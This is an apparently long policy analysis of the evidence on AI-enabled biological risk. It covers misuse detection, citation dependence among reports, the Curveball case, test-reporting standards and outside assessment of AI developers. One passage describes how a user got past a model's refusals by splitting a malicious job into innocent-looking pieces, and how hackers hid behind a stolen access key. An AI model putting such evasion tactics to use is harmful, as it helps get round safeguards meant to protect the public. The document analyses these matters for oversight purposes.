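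Other coverage focused more on safeguards. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, written for Axios the day after publication, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) said it is hard to put guardrails around biology when nobody knows how some AI systems will act. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reported that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient. It also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. That description is blunter than Klein's and gives a rather different impression of what Anthropic had found.

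The cases fit Lentzos's view better than McCallum's. Fox Business and Engadget describe the users as researchers or scientists, so they had expertise for AI to amplify and were not the unsophisticated attackers who concerned MI5. This is only weak support for Lentzos, however, because Anthropic may notice a professional who asks detailed questions for months more easily than a beginner who asks a few vague ones and gives up.

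### What a short list of cases can show

The public record consists of five ambiguous cases from one company and a statement from MI5 that the worst had not happened. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for several years without a known AI-enabled biological attack. Those who disagree can reply that competent attackers would stay hidden until they succeeded. Both arguments depend on how likely anyone was to notice an attempt.

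The table uses invented detection rates to show how much that matters. It assumes each attempt has the same chance of being noticed, independently of the others.

| Chance that investigators notice an attempt | Likely total if they noticed five | Most attempts that would still leave at least a 5% chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 28 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 298 |

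If investigators notice half of all attempts, finding none means there have probably been very few. If they notice one in a hundred, there could have been nearly 300 attempts and still a small chance of finding none. The true detection rate is unknown, and it probably differs between a careless teenager and a state laboratory. The five biology cases also don't fit neatly into the middle column, because some may have been legitimate research and Anthropic may have found others that it did not publish.

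Developers can't catch everyone simply by making their filters stricter. Suppose a million conversations about biology include ten from people who mean harm. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Somebody would then have to find the nine among the false alarms, and Klein's remarks suggest this would be hard even for a specialist.

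Anthropic's misuse cases outside biology show some ways people avoid detection. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller, more innocent-looking pieces. Hackers used one stolen access key for about three weeks, which would have made their activity look like another customer's. Splitting up a biology project might work even better, because many of its parts would be ordinary laboratory questions.

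Anyone with suitable hardware can run a freely downloadable model privately, and the company that made it will never see the conversations. The Chinese user who was working on air defences used Claude, but also connected the software to a model running on a private network. As downloadable models improve, a fall in cases at Anthropic could mean that people had stopped trying or just that they had switched to these models.

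Some evidence suggests that misuse is rare. Anthropic searched its contractors' unfiltered conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is more informative than most reports of finding nothing, because the company disclosed how many people the search covered. But a bioterrorist is unlikely to be among people hired to rate chatbots, and the result depends on how well the search detected misuse.

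A better estimate would need figures that only the developer has. For Claude, these include how many accounts Anthropic's filters flagged, how many its staff investigated and how many they decided were harmless. Anthropic has reason not to make the underlying records public, because they contain customers' private work and, in biology, possibly dangerous information. A detailed account of what triggered an investigation would also help others avoid one.

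Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so officials may know who the five groups of researchers were and what happened to their work. Another developer could check whether the same people had tried its models. They would not learn from this intelligence how many similar accounts Anthropic had missed, which the company can't know either.

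## When several sources rest on the same evidence

In October and December 2026, the heads of MI5 and MI6 both warned that AI might help people develop biological weapons. An official who then read the *International AI Safety Report* and a few think-tank papers would find much the same concern in all of them. This agreement should make the official more confident only to the extent that the writers relied on different evidence. If they all relied on the same few system cards, each new source repeats evidence the official has already seen.

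### Three kinds of dependence

Reuse causes the least trouble when a writer repeats someone else's result, names the source and keeps the meaning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists which capability thresholds recent models have reached. A note under the table identifies these as the companies' own assessments, so a reader who sees it would not mistake the table for outside confirmation.

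It is harder to notice when two writers rely on the same third source, because they may never cite each other. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, while Anterola and colleagues give a figure of 1.82 for the same model. Both figures come from Anthropic rather than from the two teams' own research, apparently from trials with different tasks.

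In a true circle, A cites B as its evidence and B cites A. Suppose a newspaper copies an actor's date of birth from an online encyclopedia that gave no source, and an editor of the encyclopedia then adds the newspaper as the source. Anyone who follows the references will find only these two sources citing each other, and no record of the birth. People use "circular citation" for both this and shared dependence, but with shared dependence a reader can go back to the original evidence and judge it, while a circle may have none.

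### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then finds a document that was three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If two more documents of the same strength rest on separate evidence, each triples the odds again, giving 27 to 4, or 87%. If they only repeat the first document, the odds stay at 3 to 4, and a reader who mistakes them for separate evidence will put the probability at 87% instead of 43%.

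Repeating a claim adds evidence if the person repeating it has checked it. If a reviewer would pass 90% of sound results and 60% of unsound ones, for example, their endorsement multiplies the odds that a result is sound by 1.5, which raises a probability of 43% to 53%. An expert panel that examines a system card before citing it therefore adds some evidence, though much less than a second experiment would.

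Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. For n equally precise estimates of the same quantity, statisticians can calculate an effective number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors in any two estimates, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance, a measure of the likely error, by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would have this same variance.

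| Correlation between errors | Five sources count as | Fifty sources count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.8, then any number of such sources counts as no more than 1.25 independent ones, so adding one source with unrelated errors would help more than adding another thousand of the same kind.

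The correlation describes whether sources would be wrong together, not how often they agree. Two accurate thermometers, for example, agree because both are right. Nobody has measured this correlation for documents on AI and biology, so officials can't use the formula to calculate how many independent sources they have. The formula does show why a fifth paper quoting the same system card adds little evidence.

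### How a company's precaution became an official finding

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a useful example to trace because each step is public. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to release a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". It adds a practical reason, that acting early let Anthropic develop and test the protections before it needed them. This second reason is not evidence of what Opus 4 could do, and accounts of the decision soon left it out.

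In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan described the risk it could not rule out as helping "a novice terrorist". Anthropic's formal threshold referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, but its staff were using the looser word "novice" well before the *International AI Safety Report* did. Ho and Berg went back to the tests and asked whether they supported the decision. That kind of checking makes a later source more valuable than one that only repeats an earlier source.

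In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues combined Anthropic's statement with similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, citing five system cards. Because developers tend to carry a precaution over from one model to the next, the five cards may reflect only about three separate judgments, one for each company. Their passage on safeguards also cites Anthropic's document on activating the protections, which is another source for the same Opus 4 decision.

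The report states the conclusion, in slightly different words, in five places: the list of key developments, the executive summary, the key points on biology, the opening of the text on biology and a box on developers' decisions. This repetition is normal in a long report that few people will read from end to end, but anyone who does may come away thinking there is plenty of evidence for the conclusion.

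The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the report under its own number, DSIT 2026/001, and the Crown owns the copyright. A civil servant can therefore cite a government publication for a claim that began as a company's explanation of how it was releasing a product. The citation will probably omit the disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent any government's views.

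By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues' table listed Opus 4 as "CB-1 crossed (precautionary)", CB-1 being Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. The word "precautionary" preserves most of that meaning, and the note about self-assessment helps, but anyone copying the table could easily leave out both.

### How one company's warning became "recent assessments"

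The second chain starts with a safety assessment that OpenAI published in February 2025 for Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online research tasks. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes this accurately and names OpenAI in the body text.

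The executive summary attributes the same phrase to "recent assessments" of language models and other commercial AI. It omits OpenAI's name, so one company's view of its own models sounds like a general finding. The plural has some basis, because OpenAI repeated its warning in April 2025 when it released o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI made both assessments, judging successive products by the same threshold.

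CSIS adds evidence from elsewhere, but its biological test results for models from three developers come from only two of those developers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reports a planning trial in which one Anthropic employee scored 91%, above the 80% that the company had set as a sign of substantially increased risk. The average score was below 80%. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the evidence on biology is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about tests his company had run on this competitor's model.

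The CSIS paper opens by quoting the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the Trump administration warned that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. The paper later praises the administration for identifying the danger, but the quoted passage offers no evidence for it. The test results in the paper come mainly from companies, though a reader might think that the government and an independent think tank are confirming each other.

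### One virology test in many documents

CSIS also cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which did come from outside the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both report scores on it, and Bengio and colleagues cite the developers' system cards as well as the original paper. The Federation of American Scientists described the test to its roundtable participants, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what a high score would mean, and Zhang and colleagues gave its questions to novices. An official could come across the test in all these places and conclude that half a dozen groups had found that models outperform virologists.

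The comparison with experts always goes back to the same 36 people. If they scored unusually low, perhaps because the marking was strict, every document that uses their average makes the models look too good by the same amount. Further papers that quote the result don't correct this error.

SecureBio separately ran the test on GPT-6 Astra and got almost the same score as OpenAI, so OpenAI probably didn't make a mistake in running it. But because both used the same test, their agreement doesn't show whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

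Anterola and colleagues consider the test validated, noting that both OpenAI and Anthropic use it. Wide use makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of risk.

### Where a circle could close

In these three chains, evidence passes from developers and test-makers to panels, think tanks and officials, who therefore depend on the same sources. The dates also rule out one possible circular link, since Anthropic can't have based its decision about Opus 4 on the 2026 report, which came out nine months later.

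The first chain would become circular if a later system card cited the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that models help novices. Developers would then be citing their own results with the added authority of a government-backed panel. Citing the report for a definition would not create this problem, so anyone reviewing a new system card needs to check what it cites each official source for.

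According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI justifies some of the principles in its safety policy by citing similar documents from Meta and Anthropic, and its policy influences other developers in turn. If every company defended its threshold by pointing to the others, the industry could settle on a standard that nobody had shown to be right. The companies' reasoning about how they should behave would then be circular, but this would not by itself create false evidence about what models can do.

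Anterola and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they tried to turn the companies' thresholds into a common minimum. The lower thresholds for biology sound alike, but the researchers warn that the agreement is "only textual" and that shared vague wording is a weak foundation. They propose using measured uplift instead, and their example of a suitable trigger is a doubling, which they take from Anthropic. A regulator that adopted this number would be taking it from a company it regulates. If Anthropic then cited the regulation to show that doubling was the right threshold, its argument would be circular.

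Language models could also make the evidence circular without anyone citing anything. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on measuring AI risks, has developed a method that combines estimates from human experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. Anterola and colleagues build on this method. A model asked to estimate biological risk may have been trained on the system cards, the official reports that cite them and news stories about both. Its estimate would look like a separate opinion, and if researchers published it, later models could be trained on it too.

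### Curveball and Iraq's mobile laboratories

American intelligence agencies made a serious mistake of this kind about biological weapons. In October 2002, they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons, whereas in earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgment mainly because of a series of reports that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. Nearly all of these reports came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball.

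A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service did not give the Americans direct access to him until 2004. The agency's officers saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to decide whether he was believable, but the analysts could judge only whether his story made sense.

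The 2002 estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but it depended almost entirely on one. Three other people had mentioned the laboratories, each in a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his story in 2003.

A senior CIA officer heard before the Iraq war that Curveball might be inventing things. He passed on the warning but did not think it mattered much, because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He later said he could not have imagined that they had so little besides Curveball.

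Other judgments came to depend on Curveball too. Analysts working on chemical weapons had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. His reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Policymakers then saw worrying conclusions about both kinds of weapon, but much of the evidence for both came from the same informant. Western intelligence services also shared their conclusions with one another, often without identifying the sources, so agreement between countries looked like independent confirmation.

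American contractors reproduced the design that Curveball had described and found that it worked, which showed that such a laboratory was possible but not that Iraq had built one. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the vehicles used, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them.

After the invasion, the reasoning became nearly circular. Coalition forces found two trailers, and when Curveball was shown photographs of them, he picked out parts that resembled those he had described. In May 2003, the CIA presented the trailers as probable biological weapons plants. They seemed to confirm Curveball's account, but that account had helped to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports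 in May 2004.

The comparison with AI has limits. Curveball made up his story, and nothing suggests that developers have invented their test results. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* can also look up a reference and see that it leads to Anthropic, while most readers of the Iraq estimate could not tell how much depended on one man. A shared origin also doesn't make a claim false, and five documents that rely on one good experiment deserve as much confidence as that experiment.

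The CIA officer's assumption is the part most likely to recur. An official with doubts about Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 might dismiss them because the international panel, the think tanks and the press all seem to have reached the same conclusion. If people in those organisations reason the same way, everyone is relying on checks that they think somebody else has made.

### Shared authors, advisers and funders

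Sources can also go wrong together because the same people produced them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the virology test. In a March 2025 paper, he, Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) warned that AI could guide people through making a pathogen. CSIS quotes this warning and later cites the virology test as evidence. Hendrycks also informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and Scale AI helped run the study by Zhang and colleagues.

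Other people appear in places where a reader would expect separate voices:

- Anson Ho, who questioned the developers' tests with Berg, belongs to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.
- Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of that report. He also led the work on the risk-modelling method that Anterola and colleagues use, and SaferAI is now doing the risk modelling for a research consortium connected with the EU's AI Act.
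- Filippa Lentzos, who commented on MI5's warning, co-wrote a 2022 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite. It described how researchers had turned a tool for avoiding toxic molecules into one for finding them.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were among the civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, which cites work by both. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and it includes people, such as Ho, who doubt that the evidence is strong. But it makes reviewers less likely to question an assumption that the whole group shares.

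Assumptions can spread between studies through a shared contributor such as Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that took part in both the RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 and helped OpenAI write test questions about biological threats. Anterola and colleagues based their model of an attack on OpenAI's description of the stages involved and checked it against Gryphon's. If OpenAI's description leaves out an easier route, both OpenAI's tests and the Anterola model could miss it.

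Some organisations that fund this evidence also contribute to it in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the Active Site laboratory trial and supplied sources for the *International AI Safety Report*. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable and publishes its own ratings of developers' tests.

A funder can influence which questions researchers ask more easily than what they find. If the main funders are most worried about novices with chatbots, researchers will study novices often and skilled groups rarely. Officials might then take the lack of evidence about skilled groups as a sign that experts aren't concerned about them.

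### Evidence with a separate origin

People who take the risk seriously can reply that the evidence comes from more than one source. AISI wrote its own questions and recruited its own participants, RAND ran its 2024 trial without a developer in charge, and the Active Site trial had a directly observable result, which was whether participants grew their cells. One way to test this reply is to suppose that all of one organisation's evidence is worthless and see which claims still have support.

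| Claim | Without Anthropic's work | Without SecureBio's work |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat experts at written questions about failed experiments | The virology test and AISI's questions remain | AISI's questions remain |
| Non-experts give better written answers with a model | AISI's virus-protocol study and the study by Zhang and colleagues remain | AISI's study and Anthropic's trials remain |
| Novices do better in a laboratory with a model | The Active Site and Los Alamos trials remain, but neither showed a clear benefit | The same two trials remain |
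| People have tried to use AI for potentially dangerous biology | No detailed public case remains | Anthropic's five cases remain |

The reply holds up well for the first two claims. The claim about non-experts used to depend on Anthropic's system card, but AISI's study and the one by Zhang and colleagues now separately support it, so an objection to Anthropic's methods is no longer enough to dismiss it.

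The reply is much weaker for the other two kinds of evidence, laboratory trials and attempted misuse. The laboratory trials are separate from Anthropic's work, but their results aren't what people worried about AI would expect. Separate evidence can also count against a claim, as RAND's 2024 trial did. Anthropic is the public's only detailed source on attempted misuse.

The separate studies still overlap, because they use models from the same few companies and most of them assess written answers. AISI and SecureBio also worked together on research in 2026, although the research was about specialised biological tools. The two studies of non-experts therefore probably provide more evidence than one study would, but less than two fully independent studies would.

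The biggest gap is in research on skilled people. Anterola and colleagues write that only Anthropic currently runs uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. Governments would learn more from a trial by another organisation, with its own tasks and judges, than from more papers quoting Anthropic's results.

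## What outsiders can and cannot check

Another organisation can repeat a company's test only if it knows how the company ran it. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a biology test and human experts scored 40%. The model might be better than most virologists, or the experts might have been tired and answering questions outside their field.

To check a company's test result, a reader would want to see the questions, or at least a typical one, and the marking rules. They would need to know how many experts took part, their fields and how long they had. They would also need to know which version of the model was tested, since the company may have released a later one, and whether the safeguards were on, because a refusal and a wrong answer can look the same in a total score. With the raw results, the reader could recalculate the score in other ways.

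### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests with 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The danger the test relates to; the score that would rule it in or out; a sample question |
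| Questions and marking | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far the markers agreed |
| Getting the model to do its best | 3 | Version tested; safeguards in place; prompts and tools |
| The model's results | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error; results under other conditions |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Number of experts and their qualifications; time allowed; the reason, if there is no comparison |
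| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer that pays people to mark written answers can ignore the criteria on marking by an AI model. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet 20.

Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the developer meets only a stated minimum. For the comparison with people, a developer earns half a point for reporting the number of experts and their qualifications, and a full point for also explaining how it recruited them. AISI's comparison with biology experts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* would score zero on this criterion because AISI left out the number of experts.

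All the information has to be in the document under review. A system card that gave a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test but didn't mention the 36 virologists would lose points, even though Götting and colleagues describe them in their own paper. Few officials will look up a second document to make sense of a number in the first, so the rule is reasonable even if it seems harsh.

One criterion addresses Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's upper threshold. A developer should report what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it recorded this before running the tests. Otherwise it could see the results before deciding what would have counted as dangerous.

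A high score on STREAM shows only that a test is well reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless one. The first version of the standard also covers only benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a trial like the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 may be worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods. The gap in the standard matters because the *International AI Safety Report* gave that trial more weight than any benchmark.

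### GPT-6 Astra's system card as an example

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains much of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for. The table gives an example from each group, along with something readers can't determine from the published information.

| Group | What OpenAI reports | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The fear that novices could make a known weapon, and a threshold score for each of four question sets | Whether good written advice would get a novice through the laboratory work |
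| Questions and marking | One set has 60 multiple-choice questions, and two others are open-ended | Whether the questions cover what an attacker would find hardest |
| Getting the model to do its best | Scores with refusals counted as failures and as successes | What Astra would have answered if it had not refused |
| The model's results | A score on each set | Whether its mistakes would have stopped a real project |
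| Comparison with people | Twelve scientists set the standard for one of the sets | Whether another twelve would have scored about the same |
| Interpretation | Astra counts as High as a precaution, and laboratory studies might change this | Whether the precaution was necessary |

A reader can recalculate Astra's score on the 60-question tacit knowledge test from a few basic numbers. OpenAI scored Astra at 63% when it counted the 16 questions Astra declined to answer fully as wrong, and at 90% when it counted them as right. Leaving them out, as SecureBio did when it ran the virology test on Astra, gives 38 right out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore passes the 80% expert standard under two of the three scoring methods. The 86% could be too high if the questions Astra refused were also the hardest.

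Outsiders can also use the number of questions to estimate roughly how much luck affected the score. A standard 95% confidence interval for 54 correct answers out of 60 runs from about 80% to 95%, so even on the count most favourable to Astra, its true accuracy could be close to that of the experts.

A reader can do these calculations without seeing any of the questions, but not for Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, because the company did not publish the number of participants.

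### Why developers and governments keep details private

Some details are dangerous to publish. A test question about how to make a virus spread more easily may contain part of the answer, and a list of the questions a model answered best could show an attacker where to start. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) adds "attention hazards", the risk that publicity about a form of misuse will give someone the idea.

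The law is another obstacle. Besides the weapons treaties and security laws that Bengio and colleagues mention, export controls can restrict who may see certain technical information. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer wants human experts to take a test covered by American export rules, but it could recruit only "US persons" and would need approvals that take six to twelve months. The developer drops the human comparison and explains why, which meets the standard.

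Secrecy also keeps tests useful, which is why Scale AI kept its chemistry questions private. A model trained on the questions could answer them correctly from memory, so its score would be a poor measure of how it would handle a new problem.

The Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, participants' backgrounds, main results, limitations |
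| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important suppliers | Full descriptions of feared attacks, detailed methods, detailed interpretation |
| Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes a government | Ways to exploit a particular model, training data, private test questions |

These tiers are more open than some current practice. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing how participants performed in tests that involve people, because this context "likely would not exacerbate risks". It also recommends that reports mention any concerns about statistical power, which readers can't judge without knowing the number of participants. AISI withheld both the success rates and the number of participants in its study of virus protocols, though those figures would normally be public under the industry's own guidelines.

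The tiers allow less openness when the results are alarming. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted wanted extra openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both positions make sense for security, but together they make a reassuring claim easier for officials to check than a warning, and officials may have to act on the warning with very little information.

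People who want more openness reply that methods and statistics can often be published without the dangerous content. Hong and colleagues did this for the Active Site trial. The Forum helped pay for that trial, although its brief, written a year earlier, recommended keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks.

Developers can also publish test questions in part. McCaslin and colleagues print a mock question with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, but a reader can still see the kind and length of answer it calls for. If even this would reveal too much, they suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as AISI, and print that body's statement in the system card.

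### Who sees the evidence, and who can remove it

Ways to let outsiders check a company's claims include independent statements, assessors placed inside the company, and legal duties to disclose. The main legal examples are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

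| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish | Who can remove details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent statement in a system card | The outside reviewer | The developer, with the reviewer's statement | The developer |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | METR's staff | METR | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The assessors, within an agreed scope | The assessors | OpenAI |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer, in summary | The developer |
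| SB 53 | The public sees reports; state officials also receive accounts of serious incidents | The developer | The developer, with an explanation |
| Government-run tests | The institute and the developer | The institute | AISI chooses what to leave out; NIST's announcement left this open for CAISI |
| Declassified intelligence | The agencies and cleared officials | The government | The agencies |
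| Publicly funded trials | The researchers and any security reviewers | The researchers | Whoever the funding agreement names |

In most of these arrangements, the organisation that a detail could harm most can also remove it. The published conclusion may still be correct, but the rules on disclosing removals are very important, because readers can be suitably cautious if they know, for example, that a company deleted half the evidence.

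### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

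METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

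An earlier exercise involved far less removal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave the assessors access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Assessors who see more of a company's secrets will naturally have more that they can't print, but these two cases don't prove that deeper access leads to more deletions, because their subjects differed.

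METR has still been able to publish views that are awkward for Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

None of these three documents is about biology. The pilot covered the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and the two later documents covered automated research. Anthropic also names SecureBio as one of its evaluators, and given SecureBio's speciality, that work probably includes biological testing. A company would have a security reason as well as a commercial one to remove details from an assessment of biological risk, so the public version could be even less detailed than METR's.

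Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

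OpenAI made similar agreements in November 2026 with METR and three other organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for an assessment of a model about to be released than for a general review of a company's practices.

Access also doesn't help much if the assessors can't run a good test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

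### Legal duties to disclose

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with a very large amount of computing power. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, summarises the law's main duties. Developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and a report on each model's capabilities and intended uses. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

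The law lets developers withhold trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they withheld and why, and keep the full version for five years. If something goes wrong, investigators could then compare what a company knew with what it published.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, requires developers to publish a safety protocol and to record and keep detailed test results. These records are useful for the same reason, but they don't help someone judge a model on the day it comes out. A company could probably comply with both laws without publishing how many people took part in a trial or how many succeeded.

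The EU gives officials more information. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess the dangers, test the models against deliberate misuse and report incidents. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material. European officials may therefore have much better evidence on biology than the public, and could make well-founded claims that nobody outside can confirm.

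### Intelligence summaries and publicly funded trials

Intelligence agencies could make their warnings easier to weigh by publishing a confidence level with each judgment. The latest American assessment does not do this for AI or weapons of mass destruction. A label alone would not be enough, since the "high confidence" judgment on Iraq's biological weapons was wrong.

Knowing what kind of evidence an agency had, and how many independent sources it came from, would help outsiders more. An agency could disclose, without naming anyone, that its judgment rested on published research or on at least two separate reports of people trying to use AI to cause biological harm. Sometimes even that would reveal too much. If only one group had tried, its members might recognise themselves and change their methods, so the agency might have to wait until they had been arrested.

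Laboratory trials are easier to make public, and governments could pay for more of them. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* called on the United States to invest in testing models and their safeguards, along with disease surveillance and other defences. A trial of 1,440 people would be large enough to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%. It would cost about $18 million, based on the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic alone expects to put into its partnership with Accenture. Enough laboratory space and willing novices might be harder to find than the money.

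Governments do not always publish detailed results from the studies they fund. Los Alamos paid for its small trial and published the details, while AISI has released two sentences about its own studies of novices in laboratories. A government that funds a trial could require the researchers to publish the number of participants, the success rates and the time allowed, once a security review has removed anything dangerous. Ideally, the government and the researchers would agree on this before anyone knows the results.

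### Proposals from SecureBio and the Belfer Center

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* starts from a 2026 episode in which American officials worried that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable and access its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. SecureBio expects a similar scramble if a model crosses a threshold in biology, where people disagree about what the threshold is.

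SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit to testing and deal with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio writes that access now varies between developers, that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that nobody has to act on the findings. It also wants standard tests, so that a score means the same thing for every model, and a rule that blocks unverified users from models' advanced biological abilities by default.

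Standard tests would have prevented some of the confusion over Anthropic's Virology Capabilities Test scores, which changed when the company changed its software. But they would not show whether a higher-scoring model makes a novice more dangerous in a laboratory, as a commenter on SecureBio's post pointed out. SecureBio's own index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, is also hard to interpret. Some newer models score below older ones because they refuse more questions, so a lower score could mean better safeguards rather than less ability.

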